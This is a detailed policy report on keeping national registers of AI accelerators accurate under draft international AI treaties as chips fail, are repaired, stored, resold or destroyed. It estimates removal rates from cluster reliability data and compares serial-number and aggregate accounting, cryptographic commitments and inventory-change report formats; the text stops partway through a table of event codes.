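# Keeping AI chip declarations accurate when hardware fails, is repaired, replaced and resold

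## What AI chip declarations contain and how they go out of date

An AI chip declaration is a state's formal statement to an inspecting body, or inspectorate, of the AI chips it holds and where they are. Proposals for international limits on AI development rely on these declarations much as nuclear safeguards rely on states' accounts of their nuclear material. In both cases, the state reports what it has and inspectors check the report. No such agreement is in force, so no state files these declarations yet, though draft treaty text exists. In ordinary commercial use, chips fail, go back to the vendor under warranty, wait in storage as spares, are retired after a few years and pass to new owners, and any of these events can make an entry in a declaration false.

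### Accelerators, servers and clusters

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor built for AI computation, together with its memory and the board or module on which the vendor sells it. The H100 SXM, the common data-center version of the H100, is a module with one large processor and 80 GB of fast memory. Eight of these modules plug into a shared baseboard, which sits in a server with its own ordinary processors, power supplies and network cards. Operators join servers with fast cables into a cluster, which can work on a single job. A repair may replace the module, the baseboard or the whole server, so a declaration has to specify which of these it counts. The proposals count accelerators, so each H100 SXM module counts as one.

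They do so because training a leading AI model takes a great many accelerators at once. Google's PaLM language model, for instance, occupied about 6,000 chips for two months, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Accelerators are also expensive and specialized, and few factories can make them. The most detailed draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on these facts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting work on superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and put runs above 10^22 under supervision. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do,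 but they argue that nobody can reliably predict that before training. They limit computation instead, because it requires chips that inspectors can find and count.

Chips differ in speed, so the draft needs a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 SXM, which the draft sets at 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. It also expresses the unit as total processing performance, or TPP, a measure that takes the length of the numbers into account:

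TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-and-adds a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. Sixteen H100s together perform 15,824 TFLOP/s, so anyone who confuses TPP with TFLOP/s when filling in the form will make the entry wrong by a factor of sixteen.

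The draft also uses a threshold of 16. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits a second connect their servers, or if they are networked to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore a covered cluster, but two only equal the threshold.

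The memory limit is meant to stop developers from spreading a banned training run over many small sets of chips. Clusters of some chip models reach it long before they reach the speed limit. Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down for sale in China, has about 15% of the H100's speed but 96 GB of memory. Fourteen H20s exceed the 1,280 GB limit with the combined speed of about two H100s. A declaration that gave only H100-equivalents would make that cluster look exempt.

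Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of sixteen partly by working out how long a violator would need to perform a given amount of computation. Sixteen H100s, running on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. They also considered cost. Sixteen H100s sold for around $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would exceed the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say the threshold might have to be lowered, for example to eight. A lower threshold would leave less room for mistakes in the count.

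### What a state would have to report

Article V of the draft would give each state 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate. A large data center could stay where it is and remain privately owned. The register must give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their interconnects, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Each state must then send an updated and accurate register at least every 90 days. Smaller sets of chips may stay outside the declared facilities if their owners do not pool them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring or use them for prohibited training.

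A state must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and the transfer cannot go ahead until the technical body approves it. A two-week wait is manageable for a planned sale but much harder to fit into a warranty exchange. Inspectors may observe the transfer. For a shipment between countries, both governments agree on the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. Emergency transfers for safety or security may go ahead with notice given as soon as practicable.

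Under the article's last paragraph, broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips all count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell the components without express permission. The rule removes the easiest explanation for a missing chip, that it broke and somebody threw it out. A correct register would therefore include chips that no longer work. Because Article V does not require the register to list each chip's condition, adding up the entries would overstate the computing power that the state could use.

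The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex and gives no figure for how many wrong entries a register may contain and still count as accurate.

Baker had sketched a similar system two years earlier, drawing on the history of nuclear arms control. States would tell an international organization about the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips, and keep the information up to date. They would also report the machines that make the chips. Baker's version is stricter than Article V about identity, since every chip must be designed to carry a unique identifier. It is also stricter about location, allowing data-center chips only in production facilities, data centers, storage, facilities that destroy them, or time-limited transit between these. The list leaves out repair shops, which is a gap because this hardware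 often goes back to the vendor. Baker offered the scheme as evidence that reliable chip accounts are possible and said it was not a policy suggestion.

### Chip tracking in United States law

Neither text has legal force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. A narrower kind of tracking is closer to becoming law in the United States. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to curb chip smuggling to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. Scott's was the last approval the plan needed, according to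 Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 4, Congress had not released the final package, and the act was not law.

The Chip Security Act concerns where exported chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must help show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it could involve facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip that reveal its location. The Senate bill as introduced would also require exporters to report chips that had been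 diverted, tampered with or found somewhere other than the licensed location, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

These measures would not create a national register. The bill excludes chips that stay in the United States, and it is meant to catch diversion, so a chip that fails at its approved address is largely outside its purpose. Periodic audits or inventories at the foreign site would produce something closer to an Article V register, but they are only one of the permitted mechanisms. Location signals would be a poor substitute because a failed chip stops sending them, and a stolen chip may also stop.

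### Two kinds of error

Ordinary maintenance can leave a register listing chips that are dead or gone and omitting chips that work. Suppose a hypothetical data center has 100,000 H100s in 12,500 eight-chip servers, and assume technicians remove 5% of the chips each year because of faults. That is nearly 14 chips a day, or about 1,230 in the 90 days between two updates. If the operator returns the faulty chips to the vendor and fills every slot from new deliveries, a register that was accurate when filed will have about 1,230 stale entries by the end of the period and lack about 1,230 chips that are now running. These errors arise without any cheating, and the total is still 100,000.

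A broken chip in a locked cabinet at the declared site still has a correct entry, because Article V requires the state to go on declaring the chip until someone certifies its destruction. The entry goes stale when the chip leaves for a repair depot, a buyer or a scrapyard and the register still shows it at the data center. If somebody moves a working chip to a secret site, that creates two errors at once, a stale entry at the old address and an unlisted chip at the new one.

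Inspectors should worry far more about working chips missing from the list than about dead chips still on it. A dead chip on the list exaggerates the state's capacity and wastes inspectors' time, but it can't be used to train a model. Working together, the 1,230 replacement chips could train a model with 10^24 operations in under ten days, on the same assumptions that give sixteen H100s two years. The state might also be able to hide them. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but think it unclear whether they could find sites of 1,000.

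Missing chips are also much easier to detect than unlisted ones. Baker describes inspectors picking identifiers at random from the register and asking the operator to produce the chips. The number they need to check is roughly

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where N is the number of chips on the list, M the number missing and p the chance of catching at least one. If 1,000 of 100,000 listed chips have vanished, a check of 230 finds a gap nine times out of ten. No sample from the list can find a chip that was never on it. For that, inspectors have to begin with the hardware, counting what is in the server rooms and comparing identifiers with the register, and they have to look for rooms and buildings that the state has not declared. Nuclear inspectors learned this at some cost. As Baker recounts, a safeguards system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared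 ones.

Stale entries matter mainly because they make unlisted chips harder to find. At the hypothetical site, with its 1,230 honest but outdated entries, a check of 230 listed chips would on average find nearly three missing. Those absences would have an innocent explanation, but a diverted chip would look the same until someone traced the paperwork. Undeclared chips are even easier to hide if the inspectorate compares only totals, because each dead chip still listed offsets one undeclared working chip at the site.

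An operator who neglects the register for a year and then clears out old entries by writing off several thousand chips at once can include chips that still work. Baker lists falsely reporting that chips have been melted as one way to divert them, and suggests placing inspectors and cameras where chips are destroyed, or requiring owners to store old chips until they are obsolete.

Article V uses the supervised route, which leaves too many chips on the register. That is probably safer than listing too few, but it has a weakness. If the imaginary site returned no chips to the vendor and destroyed none, it would add 5,000 supposedly broken chips to its shelves every year, and a working chip labelled "faulty" would be hard to pick out without a test. The actual number would depend on the removal rate, for which 5% is only a placeholder.

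## Estimating how many chips fail and are replaced

Operators rarely publish how many accelerators they remove from their servers. Reports on large clusters usually give errors, interrupted jobs or hours of downtime instead, so anyone replacing the 5% placeholder with a real number has to work from figures like these. An operator can log thousands of errors for every chip that leaves the building, and the register changes only when a chip leaves.

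### Errors, interruptions, repairs and removals

An error is an event that a chip's driver software records in a log. Many errors need no attention. For example, the memory on a modern Nvidia data-center chip corrects a single flipped bit automatically. After a double-bit error, which it can detect but not correct, the chip can substitute a spare row of memory for the faulty one.

An interruption happens when a fault stops a job. Thousands of chips work in step on a large training run, so one bad chip or cable can halt all of them. The same hardware can often keep working afterwards. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites figures from ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the software could resolve 73%.

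In a repair in place, staff reset the chip, reboot the server or push a loose module back into its socket. The same chip returns to service in the same slot, so its register entry stays correct. In a removal, a technician takes the chip away, and its entry becomes outdated once the chip leaves the site.

Error counts can far exceed the number of chips replaced. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 chips of Nvidia's Ampere generation (the A100 and the cheaper A40) logged 63,253 serious errors, or about 32 per chip per year. Nearly 39,000 of these were memory errors of a single type, and one chip produced 99% of those memory errors. Double-bit errors affected only six chips, and failures to substitute a spare row affected four. Cui and colleagues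 think it likely that staff replaced these chips, which number at most ten in about 2,000 chip-years, or 0.5% a year. This figure leaves out chips replaced for other faults, so Delta's full removal rate was probably higher.

### Converting Meta's interruption counts

Meta has released more useful figures for AI training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about nine a day for the whole job. The paper sorts 678 interruptions by cause. The last column of the table here is this report's judgement of whether the accelerator itself was at fault.

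| Cause | Interruptions | Share | Accelerator at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 155 | 22.9% | Yes |
| PCIe devices (parts on the server's internal data links) | 122 | 18.0% | Sometimes |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% | Unclear |
| Faulty GPU compute | 50 | 7.4% | Yes |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% | No |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% | No |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% | Rarely |
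| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% | Unclear |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% | Sometimes |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% | No |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% | No |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 8 | 1.2% | Yes |
| GPU thermal interface and sensors | 1 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Server memory, cooling and unknown causes | 11 | 1.6% | Mostly no |

The conversion to an annual rate per chip takes two steps. The first spreads the interruptions over the chips:

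(2.3 ÷ 1,000) × 365 ÷ 8 = 0.105 interruptions per chip per year

The second estimate counts only interruptions caused by accelerator faults. GPU memory, compute, SRAM and thermal faults account for 214 of the 678 interruptions, or 31.6%, which gives a rate of 3.3% per chip per year. Including all PCIe faults raises the total to 336 and the rate to about 5%.

This is only a rough guide to removals. Some of the 214 interruptions probably ended with a reset rather than a removal. A faulty chip can also stop a job several times before anyone finds it. Meta traced the 37 numerical interruptions to only seven servers. Some of the PCIe faults were in solid-state drives rather than chips. Salpekar and colleagues write that automation removed the faulty servers, but software can only take a server out of a job, and a technician may later have put it back with every chip still in place.

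Other omissions bias the estimate downward. Chips that fail a health check between jobs, or that staff remove as a precaution, don't interrupt a job and so aren't counted. Repairs can also remove more chips than are faulty. If technicians exchanged a whole eight-chip baseboard in one repair out of ten, 5,000 faults a year would send 8,500 chips out of the building.

Meta's history shows why interruptions are an unreliable measure of how many chips fail and are replaced. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days for Llama 3, an earlier Meta model trained on up to 16,384 H100s. That is at least 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day, so Meta's rate has since fallen by about 40%. Faulty GPU compute was the leading cause and is now fourth, which Salpekar and colleagues attribute to fixes for specific faults and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". An operator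 that isolates suspect chips sooner will have fewer interruptions but may well send more chips away for repair.

Salpekar and colleagues separately report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. That is nearly three times the rate expected from the 2.3 figure. At 2.3 daily interruptions per 1,000 servers, 12,500 servers would have 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. The larger cluster spans several buildings and has more network equipment to fail, which may explain part of the difference. The counts by cause come from the 32,000-GPU job, so applying them to the 18-minute figure would be guesswork.

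### Figures from other clusters

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an IBM figure that 2–5% of nodes (servers in a cluster) have a hardware failure each month. That amounts to 24 to 60 failures a year for every 100 servers. If each server held eight accelerators and each failure led to the removal of exactly one, 3–7.5% of accelerators would be removed each year. Drives, ordinary memory and power supplies also fail, so the true rate for accelerators is probably lower.

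Estimates from smaller clusters are less precise. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* had 17 failures in 55 days, or about 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day at eight GPUs each. With so few failures, the difference from Llama 3's rate could be due to chance. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), on a small language model, describes a cluster of several thousand GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate started at 2% and fell to 0.1% as engineers dealt with recurring faults. A new site may therefore replace hardware much faster in its first months than an annual average suggests. On the same cluster, machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair. The engineers kept these machines out of large training jobs, but they would still belong in the register.

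Failure rates also vary by chip model. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which H100s with 96 GB of memory had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s with 40 GB. Part of the reason may be that the H100s had 2.4 times as much memory. Delta's 0.5% comes from Ampere chips, so it is a poor basis for estimating removals at an H100 site.

Cui and colleagues found that each of Delta's GPU servers was available 99.5% of the time, which leaves about seven minutes of downtime a day. After simulating larger systems and longer jobs, they concluded that operators would need 5–20% more capacity to cover failures. That range describes how much extra hardware a site might hold. It shouldn't be used as a removal rate, because much of the downtime comes from draining and rebooting servers.

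### The Titan supercomputer

Few public records follow individual accelerators through a machine's whole life. The fullest may be the one for Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from late 2012 to August 2019. Titan had 18,688 GPU slots, each holding one Nvidia K20X. The laboratory gathered serial numbers in repeated inventory runs. Shankar, Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) released the data with *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, including a record for each GPU of its serial number, position, time in service and how it failed, if it did. The data cover more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. Min, Wang and Chen (2026) used them in *SSH-Net* to test a method of predicting failures.

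Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues describe the events behind the last round in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. Titan at first had one failure a week, while its operators had projected one a day. Failures began to climb in July 2015, and at the worst point Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day. Each node had one GPU, so that rate is equivalent to losing 23% of the machine's GPUs in a year.

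The cause was a resistor on the GPU's circuit board. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that silver sulfide formed on the resistor and eventually broke the circuit. The only remedy was to replace the GPU module. An electrical current through the resistor was enough to cause the damage, even when the GPU wasn't running a job. Powered standby chips at an AI site could therefore fail from a defect of this kind without ever having run a job.

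Staff normally pulled a GPU only after it had produced several double-bit errors, because even a healthy GPU occasionally produces one. By the time engineers identified the defect in late 2016, Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, so the laboratory could not replace them all. Nvidia ranked the GPUs by predicted risk, using their age, location and exposure to heat. The ranking was over 90% accurate at the peak of the problem. More parts later turned up or came from new production, and by July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs, just over half the machine.

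Many of those GPUs had not failed. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analyzed 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory had installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with double-bit errors and 1,127 "fell off the bus", meaning that the server lost contact with them, for a total of 4,220 recorded failures. According to Zimmer and colleagues, 9,188 older GPUs were still in the machine after the replacements, so about 10,100 had been removed. The two sources may separate old GPUs from new ones slightly differently, but together they suggest that nearly 6,000 GPUs were removed without a recorded failure, so an inspector would have been wrong to assume that every removed chip was broken.

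Titan also shows the limits of a single annual rate, which treats a chip as equally likely to fail in its first year and its fourth. Survival analysis allows the risk to change with age. It also uses the chips that never failed, by counting each one as a survivor up to the day it left or the records ended. The standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, gives the share of chips that would still be working at age t:

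S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every age up to t at which a chip failed

Here d is the number of chips that failed at that age and n is the number still in service just before that age. If 1,000 chips reach three years old and 20 fail that day, the estimate falls by 2%, regardless of how many working chips staff had already withdrawn.

With this method, Min and colleagues found that off-the-bus failures were most common at around 3.5 years. Double-bit errors peaked twice, first at about the same age. GPUs installed from 2016 onward followed a different pattern, so the analysts kept them separate. Heat had a large effect, with GPUs near the top of a rack failing sooner and more often than those lower down. Zimmer and colleagues put the failure rate after the replacements at one a day among the 9,500 newer GPUs and five a day among the 9,188 older ones. That works out at 3.8% and 20%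 a year for the same model in the same room.

The peak at 3.5 years reflects a defective resistor, so it does not predict when H100s will fail. But a bad batch can also multiply the H100's removal rate for a year or two. An inspectorate that sees such a jump should ask for the vendor's diagnosis before it suspects diversion, though a real wave of failures would also make it easier to hide the diversion of working chips.

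Over Titan's life, more than 30,000 GPUs passed through its 18,688 slots, so at least 11,300 were replacements. That is about 9% of the slots a year, counting both failures and precautionary replacements. Some GPUs also moved between slots. The analysts assigned each of these to the slot where it had served longest, which is reasonable for statistics but would give a register the wrong location.

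### The example site

The remaining worked examples use the same hypothetical data center with 100,000 H100s, called the example site. Its 5% removal rate matches the higher of the two estimates from Meta's data and is near the middle of the range derived from IBM's figure. The rate is a little above that of Titan's newer GPUs and well below Titan's lifetime average. A real site's rate could easily be 3% or 8%.

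At 13.7 removals a day, the number of chips away for repair at any time depends on how long each one is gone:

chips away = removals per day × days away

If 13.7 chips are removed per day and each repair takes 30 days from removal to return, about 411 chips (13.7 × 30) are away at any time. This relation, called Little's law, holds for long-run averages as long as the flow is steady. If repairs start taking 60 days, the number away eventually doubles to 822, even though the failure rate hasn't changed.

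| Annual removal rate | Removals a year | Removals a day | Away at once (30-day repair) | Removals in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (Meta's chip faults alone) | 3,300 | 9.0 | 271 | 814 |
| 5% (example site) | 5,000 | 13.7 | 411 | 1,233 |
| 7.5% (top of the range from IBM's figure) | 7,500 | 20.5 | 616 | 1,849 |
| 23.4% (Titan's worst period) | 23,400 | 64 | 1,930 | 5,780 |

These quantities are large compared with the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The example site removes 16 chips in about 28 hours, and the 411 chips at the depot, once repaired, would be enough for two dozen clusters over the threshold.

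If chips failed independently at a steady 5% a year, the number of failures in 90 days would be within about 70 of 1,233 in 19 quarters out of 20. Failures at a real site come in clusters, as they did on Titan, so the count would vary more. A quarter with 1,400 removals would therefore justify asking questions but would be weak evidence of cheating.

Uncertainty about the rate is a bigger problem. Suppose the true rate is 3.3% and the operator of a large data center reports 5%. The difference is 1,700 working chips a year, which the operator could move elsewhere while its figures still looked normal. Within eight months, it could supply a secret site of 1,000 chips, small enough that intelligence services might miss it. An inspectorate could narrow the range by asking each operator for its removal history, broken down by chip model, installation date and position in the rack. Installation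 date and position accounted for much of the variation on Titan, and they would make it easier to compare one site's claims with another's.

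## Choosing between serial numbers and totals, and reporting changes

A register can list every chip by its own identifier (item-level accounting) or give only totals, such as the number of each model at each site (aggregate accounting). Published proposals differ on which to require. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts its plan for an international chip agreement with unique identifiers and a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would have to report transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would collect production volumes, technical specifications and sales records from manufacturers, with serial tracking optional. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues always requires quantities, but requires serial numbers only where available.

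### One month in two registers

Suppose technicians remove four H100s from their slots at the example site in one month. Two have failed, and the vendor takes both back. It replaces one with another H100 and the other with an H200, a later model with the same speed on 16-bit numbers but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. The technicians put the third chip, which still works, in a storage room at the site. The operator sells the fourth.

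| Event | Item-level register | Total by model | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed H100 replaced by an H100 | One number leaves, another arrives | No change | No change |
| Failed H100 replaced by an H200 | One number leaves, another arrives with a new model name | −1 H100, +1 H200 | No change |
| Working H100 moved to storage | Same number, now marked "spare" | No change | No change |
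| Working H100 sold | One number leaves, with the buyer's name | −1 H100 | −1 |
| Month's end | Full history of six chips | 99,998 H100s and 1 H200 | 99,999 |

Anyone who saw only the H100-equivalent total would conclude that the site had lost one chip and nothing else had happened. Totals by model also show the H200, which matters under the draft treaty because ten H200s exceed its memory limit. The move to storage would show up only if the operator reported installed and stored chips separately.

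Over longer periods, more removals and additions offset each other and don't show up in the total. At a 5% annual removal rate, about 23% of the original chips would be gone after five years, and the total could still be 100,000. Oak Ridge could count Titan's replacements only because its inventory runs recorded serial numbers.

Serial numbers let an inspector check each exchange with the vendor, which should have received the old chip and shipped the new one. Suppose the operator instead repaired the failed H100 itself, sent it to a secret site and bought another to fill the slot. The total would be correct, but the vendor would have no record of the old chip's return.

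Totals also make it easier to hide missing chips. An operator could buy dead H100s cheaply and put them in place of working ones, and a simple count would still match the declared total. A state with several data centers could move the same chips between them ahead of the inspectors, who would count them twice. A list of serial numbers exposes both tricks, provided that nobody has altered the identifiers. It also lets inspectors identify undeclared chips as soon as they find a rack of H100s whose numbers are not on the list. With only a total, they would have to count all 100,000 chips to learn that there were too many.

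### The cost of listing every chip

A single warranty exchange can involve five events: a technician finds the fault, the operator sends the chip away, a replacement arrives, the vendor confirms that it will keep the old chip, and a technician installs the new one. At 5,000 removals a year, that makes 25,000 events, or 68 a day. Three of the five, or 15,000 events a year, involve someone outside the site. A register of totals needs only a new set of figures every 90 days.

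The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, estimates that its form for a nuclear material transaction takes an hour and a quarter to complete. At that rate, 15,000 separate notices would take 18,750 hours a year, the work of about ten people. If the operator instead batched them into one weekly notice for each of the three events, listing all the chips involved, it would file 156 notices a year and spend under 200 hours on them. Chip notices should also be quicker to prepare than the NRC form, since there are no weights or isotopes to enter and a scanner can read the serial numbers.

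Typing errors are a more persistent problem. If staff enter one serial number in a thousand wrongly, the example site's first list will contain about 100 mistakes. Each creates two discrepancies, an entry that matches no chip and a chip that matches no entry. A random check of 230 entries would have about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of these mistakes, which would make a chip look missing. Inspectors could usually resolve this by finding a chip whose number differed by one digit. Errors in totals are rarer but harder to trace. If a clerk types 1,320 replacements instead of 1,230, the records will be wrong by 90 chips and won't show which ones.

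Someone must also make the owners report. This is easiest for new chips. When Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, studied a possible US chip registry before the 2024 election, Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so a government could register new chips by dealing with two or three companies. Later transfers between foreign owners were much harder to cover, because the United States would have needed to drastically expand its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad. An international agreement would avoid that difficulty by having each state collect reports from its own operators.

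### The case for totals

Operators have good reason to keep serial numbers to themselves. Matched with a vendor's records, a serial list shows when an operator bought its chips and from whom. Successive lists show how often the chips fail. If a vendor numbers its chips in sequence, a list may even reveal how many it has made. Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production in this way, from the serial numbers on captured tanks. For k numbers drawn at random from a series that starts at 1, with m the highest, the usual estimate of the series' length is

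N ≈ m + m/k − 1

If the highest serial number among ten chips is 9,000, an observer could estimate a production run of about 9,900. A vendor could prevent this estimate by issuing numbers in random order.

States also have a military worry, because a government could reasonably see the register as a target list. Scher and colleagues say an advantage of their draft is that chips gathered in declared facilities are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

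But a total for each site reveals the site's location and capacity as fully as a serial list does. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Serial numbers add mostly commercial information, which an agreement can protect by restricting who reads the list.

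Totals are also simpler, and they measure what the treaty limits. One working H100 can do the same calculations as any other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way for a data center to rule out a banned training run, which is to account for enough of its chips' working time that too little is left for a violation. The example site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days (100,000 × 24 × 90), and calculating that total doesn't require serial numbers.

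The calculation fails if some of the chips are working elsewhere. A thousand diverted H100s would supply 2.2 million chip-hours in the same period that the calculation would miss. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the declared chips and set up cameras to make sure the chips stay in the building. That might be enough for a data center where nothing moves. But at the example site, about 14 chips leave every day for ordinary reasons, and a camera can show a box leaving but not which chip is inside. The total is the right measure of what a state could train, but with this much turnover inspectors need the list of serial numbers to check it.

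### Keeping the list private

One compromise is for the operator to file totals and keep the list of serial numbers at the data center, where inspectors can read it but not take it away. Nuclear safeguards similarly allow sensitive information about a plant's design to stay on the state's premises, where inspectors may examine it. However, the operator could edit the list shortly before a visit.

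A cryptographic commitment closes that gap. The operator has to add a secret random number to each entry in the list, then run the list through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and submit the string. The string reveals nothing useful about the list, but nobody can feasibly produce a different list that gives the same string. The random numbers are needed because serial numbers are easy to guess, and an outsider could otherwise hash every possible one and look for matches.

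In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) designed a version that a state can open one piece at a time. They had in mind North Korea, which might commit to a complete list of its nuclear sites at the start of talks and reveal them gradually. The method uses a Merkle tree. The state hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. It then publishes that hash. To prove later that an entry was on the list, the state reveals the entry and the neighboring hash at each level, and the inspector recomputes the published hash. A list of 100,000 chips needs 17 levels, so each proof takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at the common length of 32 bytes per hash. If inspectors found an H100 that the state could not match to an entry with such a proof, they could treat it as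 undeclared.

The scheme by Philippe and colleagues assumes a freeze, in which the state agrees not to move items between sites, but chips move every day. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, deal with movement by giving each warhead a "passport", a chain of commitments with a new link for every event. Because the links depend on one another, the state cannot rewrite an old one without being detected. Each update comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the change obeyed the treaty's rules without revealing what the change was. For chips, one rule might be that a destroyed chip never returns to service. The system is meant for several updates a day, but the example site would need dozens.

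Neither scheme can correct a false list. Perry and Zhukov rely on the warhead databases that the United States and Russia already keep for their own use, which are probably accurate because losing track of a warhead is so dangerous. Data center operators have a similar but weaker incentive to keep accurate records, since they need to know which chip they are returning when they make a warranty claim.

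The simplest hybrid is probably best for most sites. Every 90 days, the operator would file totals by model and a fresh Merkle commitment, and it would keep the full list on site. Inspectors would choose entries at random for the operator to open. The chained version could wait until someone has shown that it works for tens of thousands of chips.

### The inventory-change report

An inventory-change report is a notice of one event that alters the register. Both the report and the balance that follows from it come from nuclear material accounting, as set out in the *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material. The IAEA divides nuclear sites into accounting areas, and states report what enters or leaves each area but not what moves around inside it. At intervals, the operator measures what is there and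 compares the result with the records. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, a small difference is normal because measurements are never exact. Chips are more like sealed fuel assemblies, which staff can count, and for places that hold only countable items the handbook's expected difference is zero. If the records show 100,000 chips and a full count finds 99,990, measurement error cannot explain the gap, so either ten chips are missing or somebody has made a mistake in the records or the count.

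No agreed format for chips exists. The fields below are a proposal, and the example shows a replacement arriving for a failed H100.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number or other unique identifier | 0048213 (invented) |
| Model | Vendor's full model name | H100 SXM, 80 GB |
| Event | Code from the list below | RX |
| Date | Day of the event, not of the report | March 12 |
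| From | Previous site and country | Vendor's warehouse |
| To | New site and country | Example site |
| Custodian | Whoever physically holds the chip after the event | Operator |
| Condition | Installed, spare, faulty, in repair or retired | Spare |
| Linked report | Number of the related entry | Report 212, entry 3 (dispatch of the failed chip) |

The custodian needs a separate field because a chip in a repair depot may still belong to the operator. The numbering follows nuclear practice as described in *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018). Each accounting area numbers its reports consecutively, so a missing report leaves a visible gap. It also numbers the entries within each report consecutively, and a correction gives the number of the entry it replaces. The older of the two nuclear formats has a limit of 99 entries per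 report that is not worth copying. It dates from the 80-column cards of the 1970s, and the example site would need 1,011 such reports to list its chips once.

### Event codes and deadlines

Fourteen codes are enough to cover purchase, repair, storage, retirement, resale and destruction.

| Code | Event | Effect on the site's total | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BU | Bought or leased chip arrives, new or used | +1 | Next working day |
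| RX | Replacement arrives from the vendor | +1 | Next working day |
| XK | Vendor confirms that it is keeping the old chip | −1 | Next working day |
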